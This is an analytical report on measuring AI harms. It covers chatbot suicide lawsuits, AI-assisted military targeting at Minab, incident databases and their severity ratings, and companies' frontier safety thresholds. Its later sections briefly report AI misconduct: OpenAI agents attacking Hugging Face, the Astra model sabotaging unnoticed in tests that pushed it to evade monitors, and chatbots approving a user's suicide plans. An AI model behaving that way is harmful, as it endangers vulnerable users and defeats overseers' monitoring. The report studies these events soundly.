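On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Their attorneys general accuse the company of misleading people about the chatbot's safety and failing to protect children, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged self-harm and helped people plan violence. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that the states also allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. Florida had filed a similar lawsuit in June, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens more.

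The states had not proved these allegations in court when they sued. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for younger users. Even a win for the states might not settle whether ChatGPT has caused any deaths, because their main claims concern consumer protection. A court could find that OpenAI misled customers without deciding what caused any particular death.

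The private lawsuits address causation more directly. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who killed himself in 2025 at age 23. His family found messages in which ChatGPT responded approvingly as he described what he was about to do, according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). In another, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

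Both accounts of Adam Raine's conversations could be true. A chatbot's messages can show that it behaved terribly without showing that the person would otherwise have lived. People in despair are also more likely to talk to a chatbot about suicide, so such conversations would be linked to deaths even if chatbots had no effect.

The number of users makes individual cases even harder to interpret. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if their risk was average, about 72,000 would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT made no difference. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that risk by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year, a change that would probably not show up in national statistics.

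There is some evidence that chatbots can help. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But the students judged the effect themselves, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died. Companies could test this better by introducing new safeguards at different times in different places and letting outside researchers compare the results.

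Harm from medical advice can be easier to trace. In 2025 American doctors described a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The cause was clearly bromide poisoning, but the doctors couldn't check what ChatGPT had told him because they never saw the conversation.

A trial at the University of Oxford suggests that such advice often fails less dramatically. Researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where to seek care. Three AI models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without AI. Participants often left out important details, much like the beginners in the virology trial who did not know what to ask. The models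 date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### How targeting software works

Armies use AI to find targets. The American military's main system, Palantir's Maven, combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. It can classify possible targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to help rank targets and draft legal justifications for attacking them.

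Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists then check what is at each proposed target, lawyers consider whether an attack would be legal, and a commander decides whether to strike. The military calls the whole process, from finding a target to attacking it, the "kill chain".

These reviews depend on the information reviewers receive. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the software may rank it as a valuable target, and a lawyer may approve an attack that would be legal if the building were one.

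### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

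The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and by 2018 it had a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

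Officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation described other failures to the news agency Bloomberg. Planners used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes instead of hours. Some relied on it too heavily, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the staff who looked for risks to civilians, cutting their number from ten to one in the command that ran the attack. None of these specialists reviewed the school, though it is unclear whether they would have caught the error.

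### Whether data, people or software were at fault

Former military officials blamed people for giving Maven outdated information, according to Military Times. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, also thought the AI had not malfunctioned, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

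The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The outdated record is the best-supported cause, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the record before the attack, even though the school had its own website. Similar errors happened long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office.

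Speed probably made the error harder to catch. In an invented example, two of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of such errors would leave an average of 0.4 civilian buildings on the list, while hurried reviewers who catch only 20% would leave 1.6. The software can work as intended and still contribute to more deaths, because it lets people approve targets faster than they can check them.

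A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that, since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software might have helped prevent the strike, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised such a check. On current evidence, AI contributed to the strike more through haste and misplaced trust than through a malfunction.

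That conclusion could change, because the Pentagon has not published its report and the officials spoke anonymously. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, though the mission's report is not legally binding.

### Drones with onboard guidance

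In Ukraine, onboard guidance mainly helps attack drones in the last part of their flight. A pilot watching a video feed locks the drone onto a target, such as a vehicle. The software then tracks the target in the video and keeps steering toward it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

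Software is worse at finding targets by itself. Matviyuk said automatic targeting detected fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Letting a person choose the target avoids some mistakes, but once the link to the drone fails, nobody can call it off if a civilian walks into its path.

UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The investigators did not confirm that the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

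Short-range drones had killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 by April 2025, according to UN human rights monitors. People steered most of these drones, and the totals don't show how many had onboard guidance, so the number of deaths that AI caused or prevented is unknown.

### How excluding military use changes a ranking

The next table compares deaths from some of the sources above. The counts cover different periods, and the list is far from complete, so the numbers don't measure yearly risk.

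| Source | Deaths | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in the US, 2021–2024 | None found | Direct, since software does the driving |
| Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA's 2024 finding | At least 13 | Drivers' misuse apparently played a role |
| Robots in US workplaces, 1992–2017 | 41 | Probably weak, since most used no AI |
| Chatbots | Alleged in lawsuits | Disputed |
| The Minab strike | More than 150 | Maven recommended the target, but its share of the blame is disputed |

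If military uses count, the Minab strike has by far the highest toll in the table. Without it, the largest number is for industrial robots, most of which probably used no AI, and a reader could easily conclude that AI has caused very little physical harm. Including military uses can also change how experts rate particular technologies. The 2019 UCL workshop put attack drones in its middle tier, but it considered only their use by criminals.

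Some earlier rankings might have stayed the same even if they had included military uses. For example, the UK Government's 2023 assessment looked ahead only to 2025, so it would not have covered the Minab strike.

There are practical reasons to exclude war from a ranking. Civilian agencies usually have no authority over weapons, and armies keep much of the evidence secret. Harm is also harder to define in war, because armies intend to kill enemy soldiers and many people think some of those killings are justified. Counting only civilian deaths could avoid part of this problem, and would still include the children killed at Minab.

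Counting every civilian death in an AI-assisted strike could overstate the harm from AI, just as a list of Waymo's crashes alone would. AI might reduce civilian deaths by improving targeting, or increase them by speeding up targeting and allowing more strikes. Finding out would require figures for civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, in comparable places and under similar rules of engagement. No army seems to publish such figures.

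## What incident databases count

An incident database is a public collection of reported events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. In the best-known one, malicious uses such as fraud and deepfakes make up the largest share of cases, and most cases caused no more than minor injuries. These counts are a much better guide to what journalists report than to how often each harm happens or how bad it can get.

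### How cases get into a database

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles, mostly news stories they happened to read. Human editors check each submission and group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the reading habits of a small group strongly influence the database's contents.

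The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. The monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.

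Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which then had 1,460 incidents, with the OECD monitor, which had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of the gap may come from the counting method. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit months after a death can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

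Hazards can be even further from actual harm. In July 2026 the OECD monitor listed a $1.8 billion fundraising round by Helsing, a German defence company, as a hazard with "Physical (death)" among its harm types. A count of deaths should exclude hazards.

### How the MIT tracker scores severity

Neither total shows how bad the incidents were. The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to fill this gap by having a language model rate every case in the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of those harms without seeing the original reports, because commentary in them had led to errors.

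The model rates ten kinds of harm. Five are material: injury or death, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. The other five are offensive or malicious content, unequal treatment, violations of civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. Mylius based the categories on a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* had left severity to future versions, so Mylius added a scale with measurable levels. The next table gives four of the ten harms, as MIT FutureTech, a research group, worded them when it adapted the scale for an expert survey.

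| Level | Physical | Financial | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data | No impact or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
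| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance | Global democratic collapse |

Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing for every type of harm. The table classes a pensioner's loss of $9,000 in savings to a voice-cloning scam as a "negligible" financial loss. For physical harm, an attack that kills 150 people and one that kills 900,000 are both at level 4. At $10 million per life, the value used in the first section's example, those deaths would be worth $1.5 billion and $9 trillion, which belong on different levels of the financial scale. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

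The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has since added psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation to the harms it covers.

### The cases recorded by June 2026

The tracker also assigns each incident to one of seven domains from MIT's AI risk repository. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses a 10 June 2026 export of the tracker's data, which contained 1,498 incidents.

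| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The domains don't correspond to physical, digital and political harm. "Malicious actors" can include a voice-cloning scam, a propaganda video and a drone attack, while a fatal crash caused by faulty software would normally count as a system failure. The table therefore doesn't show that 38% of incidents were digital.

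The severity ratings are more useful for that comparison because every incident is rated for each kind of harm. Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5. Giudici and colleagues summarise the ratings for each kind of harm in a score that rises as more incidents receive higher ratings. The score would be 0.25 if every incident were rated 1 and about 0.92 if every incident were rated 5.

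| Harm | Severity score (direct harm) | Equivalent average rating | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.311 | 1.37 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Democratic | 0.274 | 1.14 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The average ratings come from converting the study's scores back to the five-level scale and treating the steps between levels as equal. The study does not report these averages.

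Physical harm has the lowest severity score of the four main harms in the table, just below democratic harm. But the score is an average over all incidents, including the many scams and fake videos that were very unlikely to injure anyone. If 1% of incidents each killed 50 people and the rest injured nobody, the average score for physical harm would be only 1.02.

### What the concentration index means

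The last column gives a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each severity level for direct, indirect and inferred harm, then measured how unequal those counts were. The index is high when nearly all incidents are at the same severity level.

For physical harm, that level is the lowest. Serious injuries and deaths occur in a small share of the incidents, while financial and privacy harms are spread more widely across the levels.

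A high index does not mean that a harm is severe. The index would be about 0.46 whether every incident were rated 1 or 5, because the calculation ignores which rating the incidents share. Environmental harm ranks first in the index, yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative says only one incident has a direct environmental rating above negligible.

Giudici and colleagues suggest that harms with a high index may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. They caution that a high index does not by itself mean that a harm is more severe, happens more often or affects more people. The environmental result is a good reason not to use the index as a ranking.

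### How much two experts agree

All these figures depend on uncertain ratings. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and rated each one for all ten harms. Their agreement on severity, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31.

Kappa compares the actual disagreement between two raters with the amount expected if each had assigned the same mix of ratings at random:

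kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

"Quadratic weighted" means the calculation squares the gap between two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts as nine times the disagreement of a 1 against a 2. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.31 means the reviewers' disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce, which is "fair" on a common scale for interpreting kappa.

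Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so a kappa of 0.31 does not mean that the raters agreed on only 31% of the ratings. Suppose two raters each give a 3 to five items out of 100 and a 1 to the rest, but only two of the items rated 3 are the same. They agree on 94 items and disagree on six. Chance alone would produce about 9.5 disagreements, so kappa is 1 − 6/9.5, or 0.37. All six disagreements are about which incidents were serious, which is what someone ranking harms most wants to know.

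The 0.31 figure is rough because it comes from only two reviewers and ten incidents. Several language models scored at least as high, but 0.31 is a low score to match, and the comparison was not quite equal. The researchers compared the models with ratings the two reviewers had settled on after discussion, whereas 0.31 measures how well the reviewers agreed before they talked.

One point on the physical scale can be the difference between a broken leg and a death. In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents.

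### What the news leaves out

Before a harm can enter a database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved and report it. Mengesha and colleagues think a fatal robotaxi crash in the United States is very likely to reach a database. A credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear in one. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that slow harms are also likely to be missing, because the databases define an incident as a single event.

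Editors' choices also affect the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 new incidents in the political group concern Kosovo, which has fewer than 2 million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

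Military harm gets little coverage. The same batch includes the American strike on the school in Minab and an unmanned US Navy vessel that capsized a support boat, but few other military cases. Because of secrecy, journalists often can't tell whether AI helped choose a target. The strike, which killed more than 150 people, counts as one incident, the same as a case in which two chatbots wrongly said that a photograph of the victims' graveyard showed an unrelated disaster.

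Different sources can give different proportions. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to search hundreds of millions of news articles, mostly in English and Chinese, and grouped the relevant ones into 54,386 incidents. The most common category was AI that was not capable or reliable enough (19.8%), followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.2%), fraud and manipulation (11.8%) and false information (11.1%).

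Malicious actors account for many more incidents than system failures in the MIT export, while unreliable AI is the largest category in RiskNet. Part of the difference comes from labeling, because RiskNet uses narrower categories and can assign several to one incident. RiskNet lists cyberattacks and fraud separately, but both belong to the MIT domain of malicious actors, and together they outnumber the failures. The two datasets may therefore be more similar than their rankings suggest, but neither provides a reliable estimate of each category's share of incidents worldwide.

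RiskNet's count of 54,386 incidents is also probably too high. In a test on 351 known incidents, its software produced 476 groups because it often split one event into several. If it did so at the same rate throughout, the true count would be about 40,000.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate

An incident database records harm but not how much people use AI. Suppose an AI service causes 100 incidents in 10 million uses one year and 200 incidents in 30 million uses the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 10 incidents per million uses to about 6.7, so each use is safer on average.

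In their framework, Mengesha and colleagues estimate the change in exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, separately from the change in harm per exposure. They call a trend "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both grow. They leave it unclassified when the data are too weak to tell.

They applied the framework to American driverless cars, whose recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. This probably overstates the improvement, because the reporting rules changed in June 2025 and companies no longer had to report many minor bumps. At the 2024 rate, 2025 would have had about 1,760 crashes, roughly 740 more than were recorded. For the new rules to account for the whole drop, most crashes in the second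 half of the year would have to be missing from the records. That is possible, since the insurance institute judged only 22% of the earlier crashes it studied worth reporting to the police.

Chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm show a similar pattern. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and they estimated bad responses rather than injuries.

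Rates are much harder to calculate for deliberate attacks. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted attacks on banks fail, because attackers don't announce them and banks may not notice them. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left cyberattacks on large financial firms unclassified. Physical and digital harm are difficult to compare by rate because security researchers have no equivalent of the miles driven that road safety researchers can count.

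### Common harms and grave harms

The databases are good evidence that AI-assisted fraud and impersonation are common. Both the MIT tracker and RiskNet contain large numbers of cases, and many fraud victims probably never tell a journalist. The databases are much weaker evidence that a harm is rare, since a harm that seldom appears in them may be hard to see.

Counts are even less useful for judging which harm is gravest. A hypothetical database might list 1,000 frauds that cost $50,000 each and one military strike that kills 150 people. The frauds would total $50 million, while the deaths would total $1.5 billion if each life were valued at $10 million. The strike would still outweigh all the frauds if only 4% of its harm were attributed to AI.

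Severity ratings reduce this problem but can't solve it, because the worst events are too rare to provide a stable average. A single attack that killed a million people would add one entry to the database and barely change the average physical rating. An attack that hasn't happened adds nothing, however likely it is, so a ranking that includes it has to rely on forecasts.

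## Which threats companies and regulators choose to track

AI companies have to decide which dangers to look for in a new model before anyone has used it in an attack. The largest companies publish frameworks that list a few threats and set a capability threshold for each, meaning a level of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards.

A company that lists the threats it will track is in effect ranking them above others. It tests each new model for the listed threats, and a bad result can delay the release. Other threats may still get attention, for example through rules for users, but under the company's framework they can't delay a release.

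Biological and chemical weapons are on all four lists compared below. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a similar category to its own list five months later.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets the five criteria in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next table applies them to three threats. The ratings in the last three columns are this report's judgements from the evidence in earlier sections, not OpenAI's.

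| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Election persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes | Only by a long route |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the danger | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Yes | In extreme cases | Rarely |
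| Net new | Out of reach with the tools of about 2021 | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or can't undo | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

AI could contribute fairly directly to a biological catastrophe if someone used a model's advice in a laboratory and an epidemic followed. A cyberattack could cause severe harm by wrecking a power grid. Persuasion could also lead to mass death, for instance if manipulated voters chose a leader who started a war, but each extra step makes it harder to attribute the deaths to AI.

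Hacking is easier to measure than biological threats or persuasion, because testers can have a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. Testers can also measure how well a model answers questions about viruses or how far it shifts people's opinions, but those results don't show how many people would die or how many votes would change.

OpenAI's severity criterion does the most to exclude political harm. A stolen election kills nobody directly and has no obvious dollar value, so someone could rig a national vote without causing "severe harm" under OpenAI's definition. The definition also sets a lower threshold for physical harm than for financial harm. It counts 2,000 deaths as severe, which amounts to $20 billion if each life is worth $10 million. Financial losses must reach "hundreds of billions", or at least $200 billion. Even NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack often described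 as the most expensive in history, did only about $10 billion of damage.

Under the "net new" criterion, an outcome people could already achieve can still count as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale, at a lower cost, or for a different kind of attacker. Governments could make biological weapons and hack power grids long before 2021, so both threats qualify only because AI might make them cheaper or open them to weaker attackers. Persuasion can qualify because of scale. A campaign could always send a volunteer to argue with a voter for nine minutes, but doing so with 10 million voters would take 1.5 million hours.

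An epidemic is sudden and irreversible. A blackout is also sudden, but engineers can repair the grid. Trust in the news declines over years. Voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election, unless a leader wins through manipulation and then abolishes elections. That might well be irreversible, but it would count as severe only if it killed thousands or ruined the economy.

### Where persuasion went

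Persuasion was one of four risk categories that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its framework, from December 2023. In 2024, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" for the other three. The company later dropped persuasion from the tracked categories.

OpenAI's stated reasons were that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not say which criteria persuasion failed, though severity and suddenness are the most likely. The headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) was that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". This is a little too strong, because OpenAI moved the problem elsewhere rather than dismissing it. It pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of misuse, and its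 Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave.

These measures do some good. OpenAI's investigators exposed the Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026. The same month, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to say that models should help users make their own decisions, though it admitted that current models don't fully follow the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. But investigations can only catch propagandists who are already using a model, and they give OpenAI no reason to withhold a model that is too persuasive.

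OpenAI listed persuasion as a risk again in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the legal requirements of California and the European Union (EU). The document covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI set three tiers of ability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Without a threshold for manipulation, the change is mostly one of name so far. OpenAI (2026) also said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

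### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the EU

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. A representative said the company had built new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In one design that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, one talks to a model instructed to steer them, and one talks to a model not explicitly instructed to do so. The researchers then measure attitudes again and also look at what people do.

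Google DeepMind's current list is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add to expected harm "at severe scale". DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and recommends the same protection against model theft as it does for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It decided against stronger and costlier protection because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, a slow harm may not be tracked at all, whereas DeepMind treats slowness only as a reason to limit spending on security.

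DeepMind has a second, lower threshold for CBRN weapons, which covers harm that is significant but not severe, but it has no such early warning for manipulation.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research. None is specifically about cyberattacks or persuasion, although Chinese hackers used Claude in 2025. Anthropic reserves the policy for the worst harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and handles other harms through its rules for users.

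Anthropic's research threshold is unusually exact. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if research by AI probably doubles the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain would bring an 81-fold gain, equal to two years of normal progress.

The EU's list comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. The code lists the same four risks that OpenAI later adopted in its second framework and requires companies to look for others.

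| Threat | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | EU code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Threshold | No separate threshold | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | No separate threshold | Named |
| Manipulation | Removed | Exploratory threshold | No separate threshold | Named |
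| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Under loss of control |
| AI that undermines human control | Research only | Threshold | Threshold | Named |

### What the thresholds have triggered

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with basic training make a biological or chemical weapon, though Anthropic had not confirmed this. OpenAI took the same approach. It set out stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, and in July it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached its biology threshold, without definite proof.

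Anthropic had planned these protections in four layers (Anthropic, 2026). The company limits who can use a model without the usual restrictions. Separate AI systems screen requests and answers as they appear, slower ones review conversations afterwards, and staff quickly fix any jailbreak (a trick that bypasses the safeguards).

The safeguards may have come earlier than necessary, since the 2025 models gave beginners little help in the laboratory trial. But both companies set their thresholds for people with a basic technical background, who might gain more from the models than beginners. Acting early also gave the companies time to find weaknesses in the safeguards before more capable models arrived.

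The cyber threshold has had larger effects. OpenAI divides it into two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, partly because it could attack OpenAI's own systems. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*.

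On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

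Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The Hugging Face attack was another reason for these steps. The new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20%.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and confirmed that it was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI initially planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. The Critical threshold changed what the company did, but no company seems to have delayed a model because it was too persuasive.

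Thresholds work only if a company judges its models correctly. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. Even with monitoring, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), though only in tests where OpenAI had pushed it to evade the monitors.

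Competition can also weaken the response. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, stays stricter than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. DeepMind also considers what rival models can already do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. This is a fair point, but the change leaves outsiders less sure what will happen when a model crosses a threshold.

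According to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accused the company of racing towards AI that can build itself.

### What the lists leave out

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable threats that someone has already named, so a danger nobody has thought of goes untested. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI proposed an industry-wide approach that would partly address this. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before their models passed successive levels of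 general ability. One measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Such a limit could slow a model's development before anyone had identified a particular danger, but it would not help companies or regulators decide which danger to prepare for first.

Requiring threats to be measurable excludes some physical dangers as well as political ones. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands, but OpenAI moved nuclear risks to its research list, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Anthropic's research threshold in principle covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. These choices are sensible when testers are limited, but they can also leave a danger that is hard to study with too few people working on ways to measure it.

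Companies can also miss harm that is spread over many people. In its legal framework, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. By the earlier estimate, a chatbot that raised its users' suicide risk by 1% would cause 720 more deaths a year, but each death would be a separate incident, so together they would not meet the 50-death threshold.

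The lists mostly leave out machines and military uses. The frameworks cover general-purpose models, which excludes the software in a driverless taxi. The strike on the school in Minab killed about three times the figure of 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal framework. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and California's law exempts lawful activity by the federal government.

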